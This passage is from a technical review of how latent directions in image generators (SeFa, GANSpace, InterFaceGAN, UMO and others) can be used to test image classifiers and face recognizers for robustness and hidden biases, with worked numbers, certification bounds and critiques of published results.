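SeFa's pose direction is nearly as good as the supervised one, and its largest side effect is about a fifth of its main effect. The direction listed for glasses is a failure. It changes the gender score by 0.55 and the age score by 0.46, but the glasses score by only 0.09. These numbers match the gender row exactly because it is the same direction. (The paper's text says that age and eyeglasses share a direction, but the table shows different numbers for those two.)

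One of the two causes Shen and Zhou give is correlation in the training data, where older people are more likely to wear glasses. InterFaceGAN uses labels, but its glasses direction still changes gender (0.37) more than glasses (0.24). A user can try to subtract the gender and age directions from the glasses direction, as Shen and colleagues did in InterFaceGAN, but must know which attributes to remove.

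The other cause is that glasses are too small a variation to rank highly under SeFa's criterion. Labels do help here, since InterFaceGAN's direction changes the glasses score more than twice as much as SeFa's does.

SeFa's requirement that directions be perpendicular may also explain why its gender and age directions each change both scores in the table. The gender direction raises the gender score by 0.55 and the age score by 0.46, while the age direction lowers the gender score by 0.25 and raises the age score by 0.34. As arrows on a graph of gender against age, these two effects are almost at right angles, since 0.55 × (−0.25) + 0.46 × 0.34 is only 0.02. SeFa seems to have found one mixture of gender and age and then a second mixture perpendicular to it.

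Re-scoring also depends on the predictor, which Shen and Zhou trained on CelebA. If that predictor learned to associate glasses with age, adding glasses would raise the age score even if the face looked no older. Some of the entanglement in the table could therefore come from the predictor.

### Edits that bring something along, or do nothing

Härkönen and colleagues found similar correlations outside faces. Making a car "sportier" with GANSpace also gives it an open-road background, while making it more family-oriented places it in woods or on city streets. They suggest that this reflects how car advertisements are photographed. In the face model, one extreme of the gender edit seems to place men in front of a microphone.

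When an edit changes the background along with the car's body style, a tester can't tell from that edit alone whether a car classifier depends on the body style. An attribute predictor for cars would not reveal the problem unless it also covered the background.

Some edits have little or no effect on certain images. GANSpace's wrinkle edit ages adult faces but has no significant effect on a child's face, and its makeup and lipstick edits do little or nothing to male faces. Härkönen and colleagues call these cases "disallowed combinations". When they combined a masculinity edit with an age edit, every combination worked except a masculine child.

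A direction's name may describe its effect on one face but not on another. If a tester applies the lipstick edit to 1,000 faces and half are male, about 500 of the resulting image series may contain almost identical pictures, because the edit may barely change male faces. A classifier will give stable answers on those series whether or not lipstick affects it. The tester should check that the edit worked on each image before counting the result.

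The same problem occurs in diffusion models. *Towards Controllable Image Generation through Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models* (2026) studies a model that generates each image from a vector representing its content. The paper builds a supervised direction for baldness from the average vector of bald faces in CelebA. Adding this direction can also make a face male, because most bald people in those photographs are men. PCA directions from the same model were less disentangled and harder to interpret than those known from GANs.

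### How much choice lies behind a clean label

Published examples usually pair a short name for a direction, such as "smile", with a convincing series of pictures. Vali and Bäckström describe the work involved in labeling directions. They wanted to compare their method with SeFa on StyleGAN2 faces, but SeFa's directions for that model had no labels. So they examined the first 25 with SeFa's interactive tool, which offers three ranges of layers, and then searched for a better range for each direction.

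The table below lists the edits they chose. They applied seven of these edits to 1,000 faces and measured how closely seven attribute scores followed each one. The last two columns give the named attribute's share of the total correlation and the largest share for any other attribute. None of the seven scores covered baldness or hair color.

| Name | SeFa direction | Layers | Share on named attribute | Largest other share |
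|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 4–6 | 0.74 | age, 0.11 |
| Rotation | 5 | 0–2 | 0.51 | gender, 0.30 |
| Eyeglasses | 8 | 0–1 | not measured | – |
| Race | 8 | 6–11 | 0.37 | smile, 0.34 |
| Age | 9 | 3–4 | 0.25 | gender, 0.48 |
| Bald | 15 | 4–5 | no score for it | age, 0.32 |
| Hair color | 18 | 7–8 | no score for it | smile, 0.43 |
| Smile | 21 | 4–5 | 0.46 | gender, 0.26 |
| Beard | 21 | 8–9 | not measured | – |
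| Fat | 22 | 2–5 | not measured | – |
| Makeup | 24 | 6–7 | not measured | – |

Direction 8 adds eyeglasses when applied to the first two layers and changes race when applied to layers 6 to 11. Direction 21 controls a smile in one pair of layers and a beard in another. Each name therefore describes a direction applied to particular layers, and a person chose that combination after seeing the results. The tool covers 14 layers, which allow 105 ranges of consecutive layers, so 25 directions give 2,625 possible edits, of which Vali and Bäckström named 11. Names in GANSpace also depend on the layers. Component v₀ mainly changes gender, but applying it only to layer 8 produces the makeup edit.

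Even after this search, the age edit followed gender almost twice as closely as it followed age. A test that used this edit to measure a classifier's sensitivity to age would probably measure its sensitivity to gender instead.

The correlations may also understate a direction's effect. Vali and Bäckström found that GANSpace's smile direction had a share of 0.005 on smile and 0.53 on age, although Yüksel and colleagues had found that it changes the smile score strongly. This may be because Vali and Bäckström moved each face 20 steps each way, far enough to change most people's identity. If a smile fades at both ends of such a long series, its correlation with the edit will be close to zero. Testers should therefore measure a direction over the range of edit strengths they intend to use.

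### Why clean directions can't be guaranteed

Better algorithms alone probably won't solve this. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can learn to separate the factors behind a set of images using only the images, unless it makes assumptions about both the model and the data.

Suppose that two independent factors determine every image, with z₁ for lighting and z₂ for age, and that both follow a standard Gaussian distribution. Now define two new numbers:

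u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The variables u₁ and u₂ are also independent standard Gaussians. Since z₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and z₂ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2, a second generator can take u₁ and u₂, convert them back to z₁ and z₂, and produce exactly the same images with the same frequencies. But in the second generator, changing u₁ alone changes both lighting and age. An algorithm that uses only the images can't distinguish the two generators, so it must give the same output for both, and that output must be entangled for at least one of them.

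The theorem extends this to any set of two or more independent factors z with a probability density. Infinitely many one-to-one functions f preserve the distribution of z while making every coordinate of f(z) depend on every coordinate of z (formally, ∂fᵢ/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere).

Disentanglement may still be possible in practice. Locatello and colleagues say that real data and models may have structure that a method can exploit, and they ask researchers to state which structure they rely on. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a follow-up to the theorem, adds that some models may naturally learn the true factors instead of a mixture of them.

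"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" shows experimentally that training without labels can't be counted on to separate factors. The experiments covered more than 12,000 VAEs, trained with six methods designed to separate factors on seven image collections whose factors were known. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the experiments turned up no reliable way to pick out the well-separated models without labels. These were small models trained from scratch on simple images, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a trained StyleGAN.

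GANSpace and SeFa also use information that images alone don't provide, because they work on one particular trained generator. The example above rotates the latent space, which doesn't affect SeFa's edits. If a rotation Q turns each code z into u = Qz, and the generator's first matrix changes from A to AQᵀ to compensate, SeFa's directions change from n to Qn. Moving along Qn in the new generator gives the same pictures as moving along n in the old one.

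But this doesn't make the pictures meaningful. If A responds most strongly to a mixture of lighting and age, SeFa returns that mixture from both generators. SeFa relies on the assumption that human concepts lie along the perpendicular directions that A stretches most, and GANSpace on the assumption that they lie along the main axes of the sampled codes. The theorem doesn't prove or disprove either assumption. In the re-scoring results, SeFa's assumption works well for pose and badly for glasses.

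There is some evidence that directions in different generators produce similar changes. *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization* reports that GANSpace found pose, age, skin color and smile in two face GANs of very different sizes, and Schön and colleagues found the same eight directions in their GAN and their VAE. This suggests that different models capture large variations in the data in similar ways. It gives less reason to expect the same for small or rare attributes.

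The assumption that directions are perpendicular looks weaker. *Evaluating clinical diversity and plausibility of synthetic capsule endoscopic images* describes the attributes in StyleGAN2's W space as lying along perpendicular directions, but Schön and colleagues found that forcing directions to be perpendicular increased entanglement on chest CT scans.

Using labels also avoids the theorem's limit, and a modest number may be enough. *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning* (2022) notes that earlier results required at least as many label classes as there are dimensions in the hidden factors. It shows that, under its own assumptions about the data, far less labeled information can largely separate the factors. A tester could therefore search for directions without labels, then use a small labeled set to choose among the candidates and correct them, although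 the final directions would no longer be strictly unsupervised.

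## How is a direction turned into a robustness test?

A tester applies the direction to many images at several edit strengths, and counts how often the model under test changes an answer that should have stayed the same. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose a generator trained on the kind of images that the model will receive in use.
2. Find directions and look at what each one does to a varied sample of images.
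3. Keep the directions that visibly change something and leave the correct label alone.
4. Set the largest edit strength allowed along each direction. This limit is the direction's budget.
5. Generate a series of images from each starting code, with edit strengths spread across the budget.
6. Run the model on every image and record its output against the edit strength.
7. Report the failure rate and, for each series, the smallest edit that caused a failure.

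### A lighting test with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. To test the eyeglasses classifier, the tester runs SeFa on the top layers of a StyleGAN2 trained on face photographs. The tester keeps a direction that changes the lighting and rejects one that ages the face, because aging might add glasses. When the tester varies the lighting on 50 faces, the pictures look realistic and the glasses stay visible as long as α is between −2.5 and 2.5, so the tester sets the budget at 2.5.

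The tester then generates 1,000 faces with glasses. The classifier labels 980 of them correctly before any edit. The tester leaves out the other 20 because the direction didn't cause those errors. The tester then makes ten edited pictures of each remaining face by changing α in steps of 0.5.

For one face, the classifier's score for "glasses" falls from 0.98 through 0.97, 0.91, 0.74 and 0.55 to 0.31 as α rises from 0 to 2.5. The answer changes when the score drops below 0.5, so the smallest failing edit in this series is 2.5. The exact threshold is between 2 and 2.5, and a few more pictures in that range would narrow it down. The classifier was losing confidence well before its answer changed.

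The results for all 980 faces are:

| Largest edit allowed | Faces with at least one failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 1.0 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 1.5 | 26 | 2.7% |
| 2.0 | 58 | 5.9% |
| 2.5 | 98 | 10.0% |

The failure rate is hard to interpret without the budget, since a tester who stopped at 1.5 would have reported 2.7% instead of 10%. The rate also depends on whether the tester counts faces or edited pictures. If each of the 98 faces fails on only one side (dark or bright) and keeps failing at larger strengths, 193 of the 9,800 edited pictures are failures, a rate of about 2%.

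The median smallest failing edit among the 98 faces is 2. The tester should also report that the other 882 faces have no failing edit within the budget. Otherwise, a better classifier that failed on only two faces, both at 0.5, would look worse because its median would be 0.5.

The tester should repeat the test on faces without glasses, to catch a classifier that always answers "glasses".

### Measures from robustness research

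Both results have names in research on adversarial examples. Adversarial frequency is the share of inputs for which some change within a set limit causes a failure, and adversarial severity is the average size of the smallest change that causes a failure. *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models* (Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis, 2020) applies such measures in latent space instead of pixel space. It also measures accuracy on unedited generated images, as a baseline for errors that the edits didn't cause.

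In a comparison of five classifiers on each of three image collections, robustness to latent changes correlated with ordinary accuracy but not with robustness to pixel noise. A team that has hardened its classifier against pixel noise therefore still needs to run the lighting test.

A tester can also plot a classifier's accuracy against distance in latent space. Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2022) did this for handwritten digits in *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*. Accuracy fell faster with distance for a classifier trained only on clean digits than for one that had also seen blurred and noisy digits. The plot depends on how the tester measures distance. When they measured it with most or all of StyleGAN2's style values, accuracy no longer fell steadily, so they recommend using about 100. They chose the most influential values using the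 classifier's gradients, which an unsupervised method would not have.

### Searching for the worst edit

Fixed steps become impractical when a tester combines directions, because five directions with 11 strengths each give 161,051 combinations for every face. A search can instead use the model's gradients, which show how a small change in each edit strength would affect the output.

Joshi and colleagues published an early version of this in 2019. They did not use latent directions. Their generators, called Fader Networks and AttGAN, learn from labeled photographs and have a separate control for each attribute. The search adjusts these controls until a gender classifier changes its answer. The classifier had 99.7% accuracy on ordinary test photographs. The table gives its accuracy on 500 photographs after the search, and after choosing the worst of ten random settings for each photograph:

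| Generator | Attributes the search could change | After search | Worst of ten random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fader | Eyeglasses | 52% | 89% |
| Fader | Age | 35% | 96% |
| Fader | Nose shape | 14% | 90% |
| Fader | Eyeglasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 3% | 89% |
| Fader | Age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1% | 81% |
| Fader | Eyeglasses, age, smile | 3% | 87% |
| AttGAN | Five attributes | 70.4% | 32.8% |
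| AttGAN | The same five and eyebrows | 39.4% | 40.4% |

A classifier can look robust to random changes in age and still fail on most faces when someone searches for the worst change. With five AttGAN attributes, however, ten random tries found more than twice as many failures as the search did, so the search must have missed many. Some AttGAN edits could add a mustache, which might change the correct answer for a gender classifier.

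More attributes generally led to more failures. Joshi and colleagues prove a related bound for a much simpler case, a linear classifier that separates two Gaussian clusters. If m measures how well the classifier's boundary separates the clusters, σ is the clusters' spread and k is the number of attributes an edit can change, the error rate is at most

exp(−(m − kc)² / 2σ²)

as long as m is at least kc. Here c depends on the size of the edits and on how strongly the classifier responds to them. The bound gets weaker as k grows, which fits the experiments, but an upper bound can't prove that the error rate actually rises.

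### Budgets for face recognition

*Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues, 2022) runs a worst-case search along latent directions, with an explicit budget for each. A face recognizer finds the best match for a photograph in a database of known people, and the test checks whether an edited picture of someone still matches that person.

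They generated 100,000 faces with StyleGAN, treated each one as a different person, and attacked 5,000 of them. The models under test were ArcFace and two versions of FaceNet, one trained on the CASIA-WebFace photo collection and the other on VGGFace2. An edit moves the face's code w along five InterFaceGAN directions at once:

w′ = w + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + α₃v₃ + α₄v₄ + α₅v₅

The budgets are 0.5 for pose, age and eyeglasses, 0.2 for gender and 0.8 for smile. Pérez and colleagues chose these values by looking at many StyleGAN pictures and judging how far they could move along each direction before the face stopped looking like the same person.

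Separate limits aren't enough, because five acceptable changes could add up to a different person. Pérez and colleagues therefore divide each edit strength by its budget and limit the combined size:

size = √((α₁/0.5)² + (α₂/0.5)² + (α₃/0.2)² + (α₄/0.8)² + (α₅/0.5)²) ≤ 1

The allowed edits fill an ellipsoid, a stretched ball with a different width for each attribute. For example, an edit with pose 0.3 and smile 0.4 has size √(0.36 + 0.25) = 0.78, which is within the limit of 1. An edit with pose 0.4 and smile 0.6 has size √(0.64 + 0.56) = 1.10, which exceeds the limit even though each strength is within its own budget. Using all five budgets in full would give a size of 2.24.

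The search method is projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start from a random edit inside the ellipsoid.
2. Calculate how the recognizer's error changes with each of the five strengths, and take a step that increases it.
3. If the new edit is outside the ellipsoid, replace it with the nearest edit that is allowed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then start again from another random edit, for ten starts in total.

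Step 3 replaces each strength αᵢ with αᵢ/(1 + λ/bᵢ²), where bᵢ is the attribute's budget and λ is the number that puts the edit on the ellipsoid's surface. This shrinks the strengths of attributes with small budgets the most. The step is quick because λ is the only unknown.

### How the recognizers performed

Robust accuracy is the share of the 5,000 people whom the recognizer still matched correctly after the search. Pérez and colleagues also ran the search with one attribute at a time:

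| Attributes the search could change | ArcFace | FaceNet (CASIA-WebFace) | FaceNet (VGGFace2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 84.9% | 76.9% | 71.0% |
| Eyeglasses | 95.6% | 88.7% | 86.2% |
| Age | 98.9% | 95.9% | 93.8% |
| Pose | 99.4% | 99.1% | 98.4% |
| Smile | 99.9% | 99.2% | 98.6% |
| Gender | 100% | 99.3% | 98.7% |

Varying one attribute at a time would have missed more than half of the ArcFace failures that the joint search found. The joint search made ArcFace fail on 15.1% of people, while its failures in the five single-attribute searches add up to at most 6.2%.

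Eyeglasses had the most effect on all three recognizers. They also ranked first when Pérez and colleagues calculated how much of the limit on each attribute the successful edits had used, while smile and gender ranked last. Pérez and colleagues point out that people also find it harder to recognize someone who has started or stopped wearing glasses. The ranking depends on limits chosen by visual inspection, so a larger limit for gender might have moved gender up. The attributes aren't fully separate. InterFaceGAN's age direction in W also adds glasses, so some of the failures listed under age may be due to glasses.

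Database size also matters. Enlarging the database from 5,000 to a million people lowered robust accuracy from around 85% to around 70%, because more faces were similar enough to be confused. A tester should therefore use a database about as large as the one in actual use. Attacking 1,000 or 20,000 people instead of 5,000 made almost no difference.

Changing the size limit made the biggest difference. At a quarter of the original limit, ArcFace had the highest robust accuracy, at 98.3%. At eight times the original limit, it had the lowest, at 4.1%, compared with 12.6% and 7.3% for the two FaceNets. Edits that large can turn the face into someone else's, in which case failing to match it isn't a mistake.

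Measured robust accuracy also depends on how thorough the search is. ArcFace's fell from 99.2% with one step from one starting point to 83.0% with 20 steps from each of 20 starting points. All of these figures are upper limits, because a better search might find more failures.

Pérez and colleagues also searched for the smallest failing edit, using another method, FAB. It found a failing edit for each of the 5,000 people, but almost all were larger than the limit. FAB found edits within the limit for only 3 people with ArcFace and for 10 and 13 with the two FaceNets, whereas PGD had found them for 753, 1,154 and 1,449. FAB's edits were therefore often far from the smallest possible, and their average size overstates how much change the recognizers can tolerate. A tester who reports smallest failing edits should check them with a second search method.

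### What certification adds

Certification can prove that no failures exist within a limited range of edits, whereas a search can only find failures. Pérez and colleagues used randomized smoothing, which replaces the recognizer with a version that adds random Gaussian noise to the five edit strengths many times, runs the original recognizer on each resulting picture, and averages the outputs.

If the best match has an average probability of p_A and the next best has p_B, the smoothed recognizer gives the same answer for every edit α that satisfies

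√(αᵀΣ⁻¹α) ≤ ½(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

α is the list of five strengths, Σ is the covariance of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, if p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, then Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, and the right-hand side is 1.28. With noise of standard deviation 0.25 along every direction, the guarantee covers all edits up to length 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. That includes the gender budget of 0.2 but not the whole pose budget of 0.5.

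The noise's standard deviation can also match the budget for each attribute, at 0.5 for pose, 0.2 for gender and so on. The left-hand side then equals the size defined earlier, so a right-hand side of 1 certifies every allowed edit. This requires a p_A of about 0.84 if all the remaining probability goes to one other person.

Certification takes a lot of computation. Pérez and colleagues certified only 500 people and used 10,000 noisy samples to estimate each p_A. Because p_A is an estimate, each guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

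The published version of the study, by Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2023), *Towards Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, gives the average certified radius:

| Noise | ArcFace | FaceNet (CASIA-WebFace) | FaceNet (VGGFace2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal along every direction | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Shaped like the budgets | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.44 |

With equal noise, covering the whole ellipsoid would require a radius of 0.8, the smile budget, because that is the ellipsoid's longest half-width. The second row gives the radius of a ball with the same volume as the certified region. By this measure, the budget ellipsoid has a radius of 0.46, close to all three averages. But many faces can have much weaker guarantees than the average, and Pérez and colleagues describe the certified accuracy within the allowed region as remarkably low.

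The low certified accuracy doesn't establish their conclusion that stronger attacks could fool the recognizers, because an edit the method can't certify may still be harmless. Also, the guarantees apply to the smoothed recognizer, while the attacks targeted the original one.

### Using SeFa directions in the same test

The directions in this study were found with supervision, but the search and the certificate don't require it. The proof holds for any matrix V whose rows are directions, so a tester could fill V with directions from GANSpace or SeFa and set a budget for each.

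Pérez and colleagues change w for every layer, but many SeFa directions have a clear meaning only in certain layers, so the method would need adjusting for StyleGAN. The tester can treat the 18 copies of w in a large StyleGAN as one code of 9,216 numbers and set each row of V to zero outside the layers they want to edit.

Setting the budgets would still require human judgment. GANSpace's standard deviations measure how unusual an edited code is, but an ordinary code can produce an image of a different person. The proof doesn't check whether the edited image still shows the same person either. If a direction turns one person into another, a recognizer could receive a large certificate because it fails to tell the two apart.

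### Certification along directions found without labels

GCERT (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023, *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*) comes closer to an unsupervised test. It finds directions from the generator's Jacobian, much as ReSeFa does, without attribute labels. To edit only the eyes, it takes a direction that changes them and keeps only the part that doesn't affect the rest of the picture.

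GCERT tests one direction at a time, so the edited codes form a straight line segment. If the generator and the model under test use only piecewise linear operations, this segment becomes a chain of straight pieces in the model's output. A program can then check each whole piece instead of sampling images along it. When the calculation involves approximations, some pieces remain undecided. For example, suppose the model's answer certainly stays the same along 60% of the segment, certainly changes along 30%, and is undecided along 10%. The share of the segment where the answer stays the same is then between 60% and 70%.

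Yuan and colleagues applied GCERT to a network that decides whether two photographs show the same person. They took 100 pairs from CelebA and edited one face in each:

| Edit | Share of edits that keep the answer |
|---|---|
| Face orientation | 97.6–100% |
| Hair color | 95.0–98.1% |
| Nose size | 90.3–95.2% |
| Eyes (opening, closing or adding glasses) | 60.3–69.7% |

The eye area was again the weak point, even though the directions and the network differed from those of Pérez and colleagues. Their eyeglasses result is therefore less likely to be due only to InterFaceGAN or to their choice of budgets.

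The guarantee covers only the pictures this generator makes along the segment. To make those pictures change smoothly, Yuan and colleagues retrain the generator with an extra loss that pulls each intermediate picture towards a pixel-by-pixel blend of the two end pictures. (The printed formula has a minus sign where a blend needs a plus.) Blending two head poses this way produces a double exposure instead of a half-turned head, but the ordinary training loss, which they keep, should counteract this. They also checked 10,000 intermediate pictures for geometric changes such as rotation, and all fell between the two ends as intended.

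Geometric changes are easier to interpret because they have familiar units. On handwritten digits, a simple network kept its answer up to an average rotation of 41.1 degrees, and a deeper one trained on altered copies of the digits did so up to 90 degrees. But a reader who hasn't seen the pictures can't tell how much an edit strength of 2.5 along a lighting direction changes them. A tester could also report the change in average brightness at each edit strength.

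### Direct tests with GANSpace or SeFa

Published robustness tests that use unmodified GANSpace or SeFa directions are hard to find. *SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) compares several families of methods and marks latent concept manipulation as not used for testing models. The paper's own tool is unrelated to SeFa and edits images with a text-guided diffusion model. Härkönen and colleagues suggest using GANSpace to discover biases in the GAN itself, rather than in a model under test.

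Some related work comes close to this kind of test. *Robustness and Adaptation to Hidden Factors of Variation* finds directions without labels, measures how strongly each one affects a model's performance, and adjusts the model to make it less sensitive to them. However, its generator, InfoStyleGAN, learns the directions during training, while SeFa and GANSpace extract them from a generator that is already trained. *Ensembling With Deep Generative Views* (2021) uses a GAN to make several variations of a photograph and averages a classifier's predictions over them to improve accuracy. It doesn't measure how often a variation causes a failure.

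There is therefore no good estimate of how often a SeFa or GANSpace direction would expose a real weakness. Most of the evidence comes from studies that, like Chen and colleagues', used the model under test to guide the choice of edits.

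## What is found when the search is guided by the model under test?

GANSpace and SeFa find the directions that most affect the generator, and the tester then tries each one on the model under test. A guided search instead looks for the edits that most change that model's output, and it still needs no labels for the attributes it finds. But the directions it finds are specific to one model, so a team that retrains its model has to search again.

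The criterion for selecting style channels makes a large difference. *Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) edited up to ten channels in each of 1,000 images and counted how often the classifier's prediction changed. It compared two selection methods. The method of Wu and colleagues looks for style values that differ between classes. The paper's own method, AttFind, raises and lowers every channel on many images and keeps the one with the largest average effect on the classifier's score. It then sets aside the images on which that channel had a large effect and repeats the search on the rest.

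| Classifier | Wu and colleagues' selection | AttFind, ordinary StyleGAN2 | AttFind, StylEx generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Age | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cat or dog | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Wild cat species | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy or sick leaf | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

The last column uses StylEx, a StyleGAN2 that Lang and colleagues trained together with the classifier. One loss term penalizes the generator if the classifier gives different outputs for a photograph and its reconstruction. A generator trained without the classifier works almost as well for faces, but for retinas it produced only healthy eyes, so edits could not add or remove disease.

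Some of these changed answers may be correct, because an edit can change the true label. But some channels suggest shortcuts. When Lang and colleagues asked people to describe the top channel for the age classifier, everyone used the word "glasses".

### One direction that changes almost every answer

Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, found single directions that reverse a classifier's prediction on nearly every face. They used a diffusion autoencoder, which is a diffusion model with an added short code (typically 512 numbers) that describes most of the image's content. They made many small random changes to the code of one face and ran the classifier on the resulting pictures. Then they trained a small network to predict from the code both the classifier's score and how different the picture looked. The gradient of that network gives the direction. The method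 needs only the classifier's outputs, so a tester can use it on a model available only through an online service.

The directions reversed 96% to 97.5% of answers about age and smiling, and 75% to 91% of answers about five findings on chest X-rays. But Sobieski and Biecek struggled to name one attribute that the age direction changed in every image. That direction altered a woman's skin and mouth, but mainly the upper lip in two men.

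They also repeated the age search from five different starting faces. The resulting directions changed faces in visibly different ways, but each reversed about 96% of the classifier's answers. A single search therefore finds only one of several ways to change the answer. The method also doesn't stop an edit from making a person look older, in which case the new answer is correct.

In *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022) chose labeled attributes because unsupervised directions may combine several attributes and are hard to label.

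### Keeping the true class fixed

In *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, Li and Xu (2021) try to prevent the search from changing the true class. They generate a series of pictures along a candidate direction and average the absolute change in the classifier's probability between consecutive pictures. They then train the direction to maximize this average.

For a gender classifier, the search could most easily change the output by changing the person's gender. Li and Xu therefore add a penalty that pushes the direction to be perpendicular to the gender direction and to the directions of any known biases. (The printed penalty is a plain sum of dot products, which is lowest when the directions are opposite, so a reimplementation should use absolute values.) The method needs labeled data to find these reference directions, but it needs no labels for the unknown bias.

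With age, eyeglasses, pose and smile listed as known biases, the search found lighting and baldness. A generator that makes only one class of object doesn't need the penalty, because the correct label never changes. With a generator of cats, the search found that the classifier's confidence depended on the shade of the fur. With a generator of towers, it depended on whether the tower was the Eiffel Tower.

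The numerical results are less convincing. Li and Xu trained classifiers with known biases on pictures of toys and simple shapes, and compared the directions they found with the true ones. The average cosine similarity was 0.23 for toys and 0.17 for shapes. A random direction in these 10-dimensional latent spaces would average about 0.26, so the search did no better than chance on this measure. For faces, the averages were 0.06 and 0.17 for two generators, compared with about 0.035 for a random direction in the 512-dimensional space. Different vectors can produce similar pictures, so these averages may understate how well the method works.

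### UMO's edit vector

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Diagnosis*, use CLIP to check the true class instead of a labeled direction. Their method, UMO, optimizes an edit vector Δs in StyleGAN's S space. It starts with small random numbers and adds the same vector to the style values s of every sampled image, which turns G(s) into G(s + Δs). Gradient descent then adjusts Δs to minimize

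L_target + 10 L_CLIP + 100 L_SSIM + ‖Δs‖₁

Wang and colleagues removed each term in turn while testing a gender classifier that they had deliberately trained to rely on smiling. With all four terms, the edit removed a man's smile and the classifier changed its answer to "female". The example images show what happened without each term:

| Term | What it penalizes | Result without it |
|---|---|---|
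| L_target | Predictions far from the opposite of the original answer | Hardly any change |
| L_CLIP | Changes in the class that CLIP assigns | The person's gender changed |
| L_SSIM | Loss of structural similarity to the original | The contrast changed |
| ‖Δs‖₁ | The total size of the changes to style values | Unnecessary changes around the eyes |

For a binary classifier that gives a face a 0.9 probability of being male, L_target pulls the probability for the edited face towards 0.1. L_CLIP penalizes the edit if it makes CLIP classify the face as female. The search therefore favors edits that change the tested classifier's prediction but not CLIP's.

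This makes CLIP part of the test oracle. If CLIP has the same bias as the tested classifier, its answer changes too, and the penalty steers the search away from the weakness. If CLIP misses a real change, such as the disappearance of thin-framed glasses, UMO can report a correct answer as a failure. CLIP has also learned spurious correlations of its own, including a reliance on background textures.

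The L_SSIM term penalizes changes in lighting because structural similarity compares brightness and contrast as well as shapes. A tester who wants to examine lighting should reduce the term's weight below 100.

One vector can't represent every weakness, so UMO can train several. For each new image, it finds the vector that misleads the model most and updates only that one. The printed algorithm instead selects the vector with the highest target loss, which would be the least effective one. With four vectors on a gender classifier, one changed contrast and skin tone, another changed exposure, a third added smiles and the last removed them. UMO can also search in a diffusion model by using Asyrp's edits to h-space.

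### How UMO names the edit

UMO uses CLIP again to describe the edit in words. It converts the original and edited images into CLIP's vectors and subtracts one from the other:

Δh = CLIP(edited image) − CLIP(original image)

It does the same with text for each candidate attribute. For lipstick on a face, this would be

Δt = CLIP("an image of a face, lipstick") − CLIP("an image of a face")

The similarity score is the dot product of Δh and Δt, averaged over many image pairs. A high score means that the images changed in roughly the direction expected from the added word.

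GPT-4 supplied the candidate attributes, so users don't have to suggest any. Because its list for faces included soft, harsh and side lighting, UMO could identify the weakness in the running example. But UMO can't report an attribute that isn't on the list, and it ranks the candidates even when none describes the edit well.

Similar words can fill the top of the ranking. In a check on two image pairs that differed mainly in lipstick, the five highest-scoring attributes were lipstick, full lips, lip gloss, wide lips and bleeding lips. UMO therefore multiplies each similarity score by a uniqueness score, which is 1 minus the candidate's greatest similarity to any attribute already selected. Lipstick stayed first, but the other four became lip fillers, red hair, yellow teeth and surprised. This list is more varied, but its entries aren't necessarily separate weaknesses of the classifier.

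### Can UMO find a bias that someone planted?

Wang and colleagues trained three classifiers on deliberately unbalanced selections from CelebA. For the gender classifier, they used 10,000 smiling men and 10,000 unsmiling women, but only 100 unsmiling men and 100 smiling women. They built the other two in the same way, linking eyeglasses to lipstick and age to bangs. They then used UMO to analyze 1,000 pairs of original and edited images for each classifier.

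| Classifier | Planted attribute | UMO's rank for it |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Smiling | 1 |
| Eyeglasses | Lipstick | 1 |
| Age | Bangs | 2, behind brown hair |

This is good evidence that UMO can find and name a strong shortcut that nobody specified in advance. But about 99% of the training images followed the planted pattern, so the experiment doesn't show whether UMO would find a weaker bias. Three classifiers are also too few to estimate how often it would miss one.

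Brown hair is correlated with youth in CelebA, where 85.82% of brown-haired faces are labeled "young", compared with about 77% of all faces. Brown hair is therefore about 1.8 times as common among the young faces as among the rest, so the classifier could have learned to use it.

But a correlation in the data doesn't prove that the classifier relies on hair color. Many attributes in CelebA are correlated, so the data could also appear to support a wrong answer from UMO. Wang and colleagues use a weaker version of this argument when they analyze classifiers trained on all of CelebA. They count straight hair, narrow eyes and black hair as unbalanced because most men lack them, even though these attributes were about equally common among men and women. Any uncommon attribute would be unbalanced by that standard. A better check would be to change only the hair color and measure the classifier's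 response.

Another test used a cat-and-dog classifier whose biases were not known in advance. UMO selected the same six attributes from 88 candidates whether it used StyleGAN or a diffusion model. Four also appeared in an analysis with ZOOM, an earlier method that needs a list of attributes from the user. This agreement makes it less likely that the results come from a quirk of one generator. But the six include vertical pupils and pointed ears, which are reasonable evidence that an animal is a cat. Wearing a collar, also one of the six, is a more convincing example of an attribute that shouldn't affect the classification.

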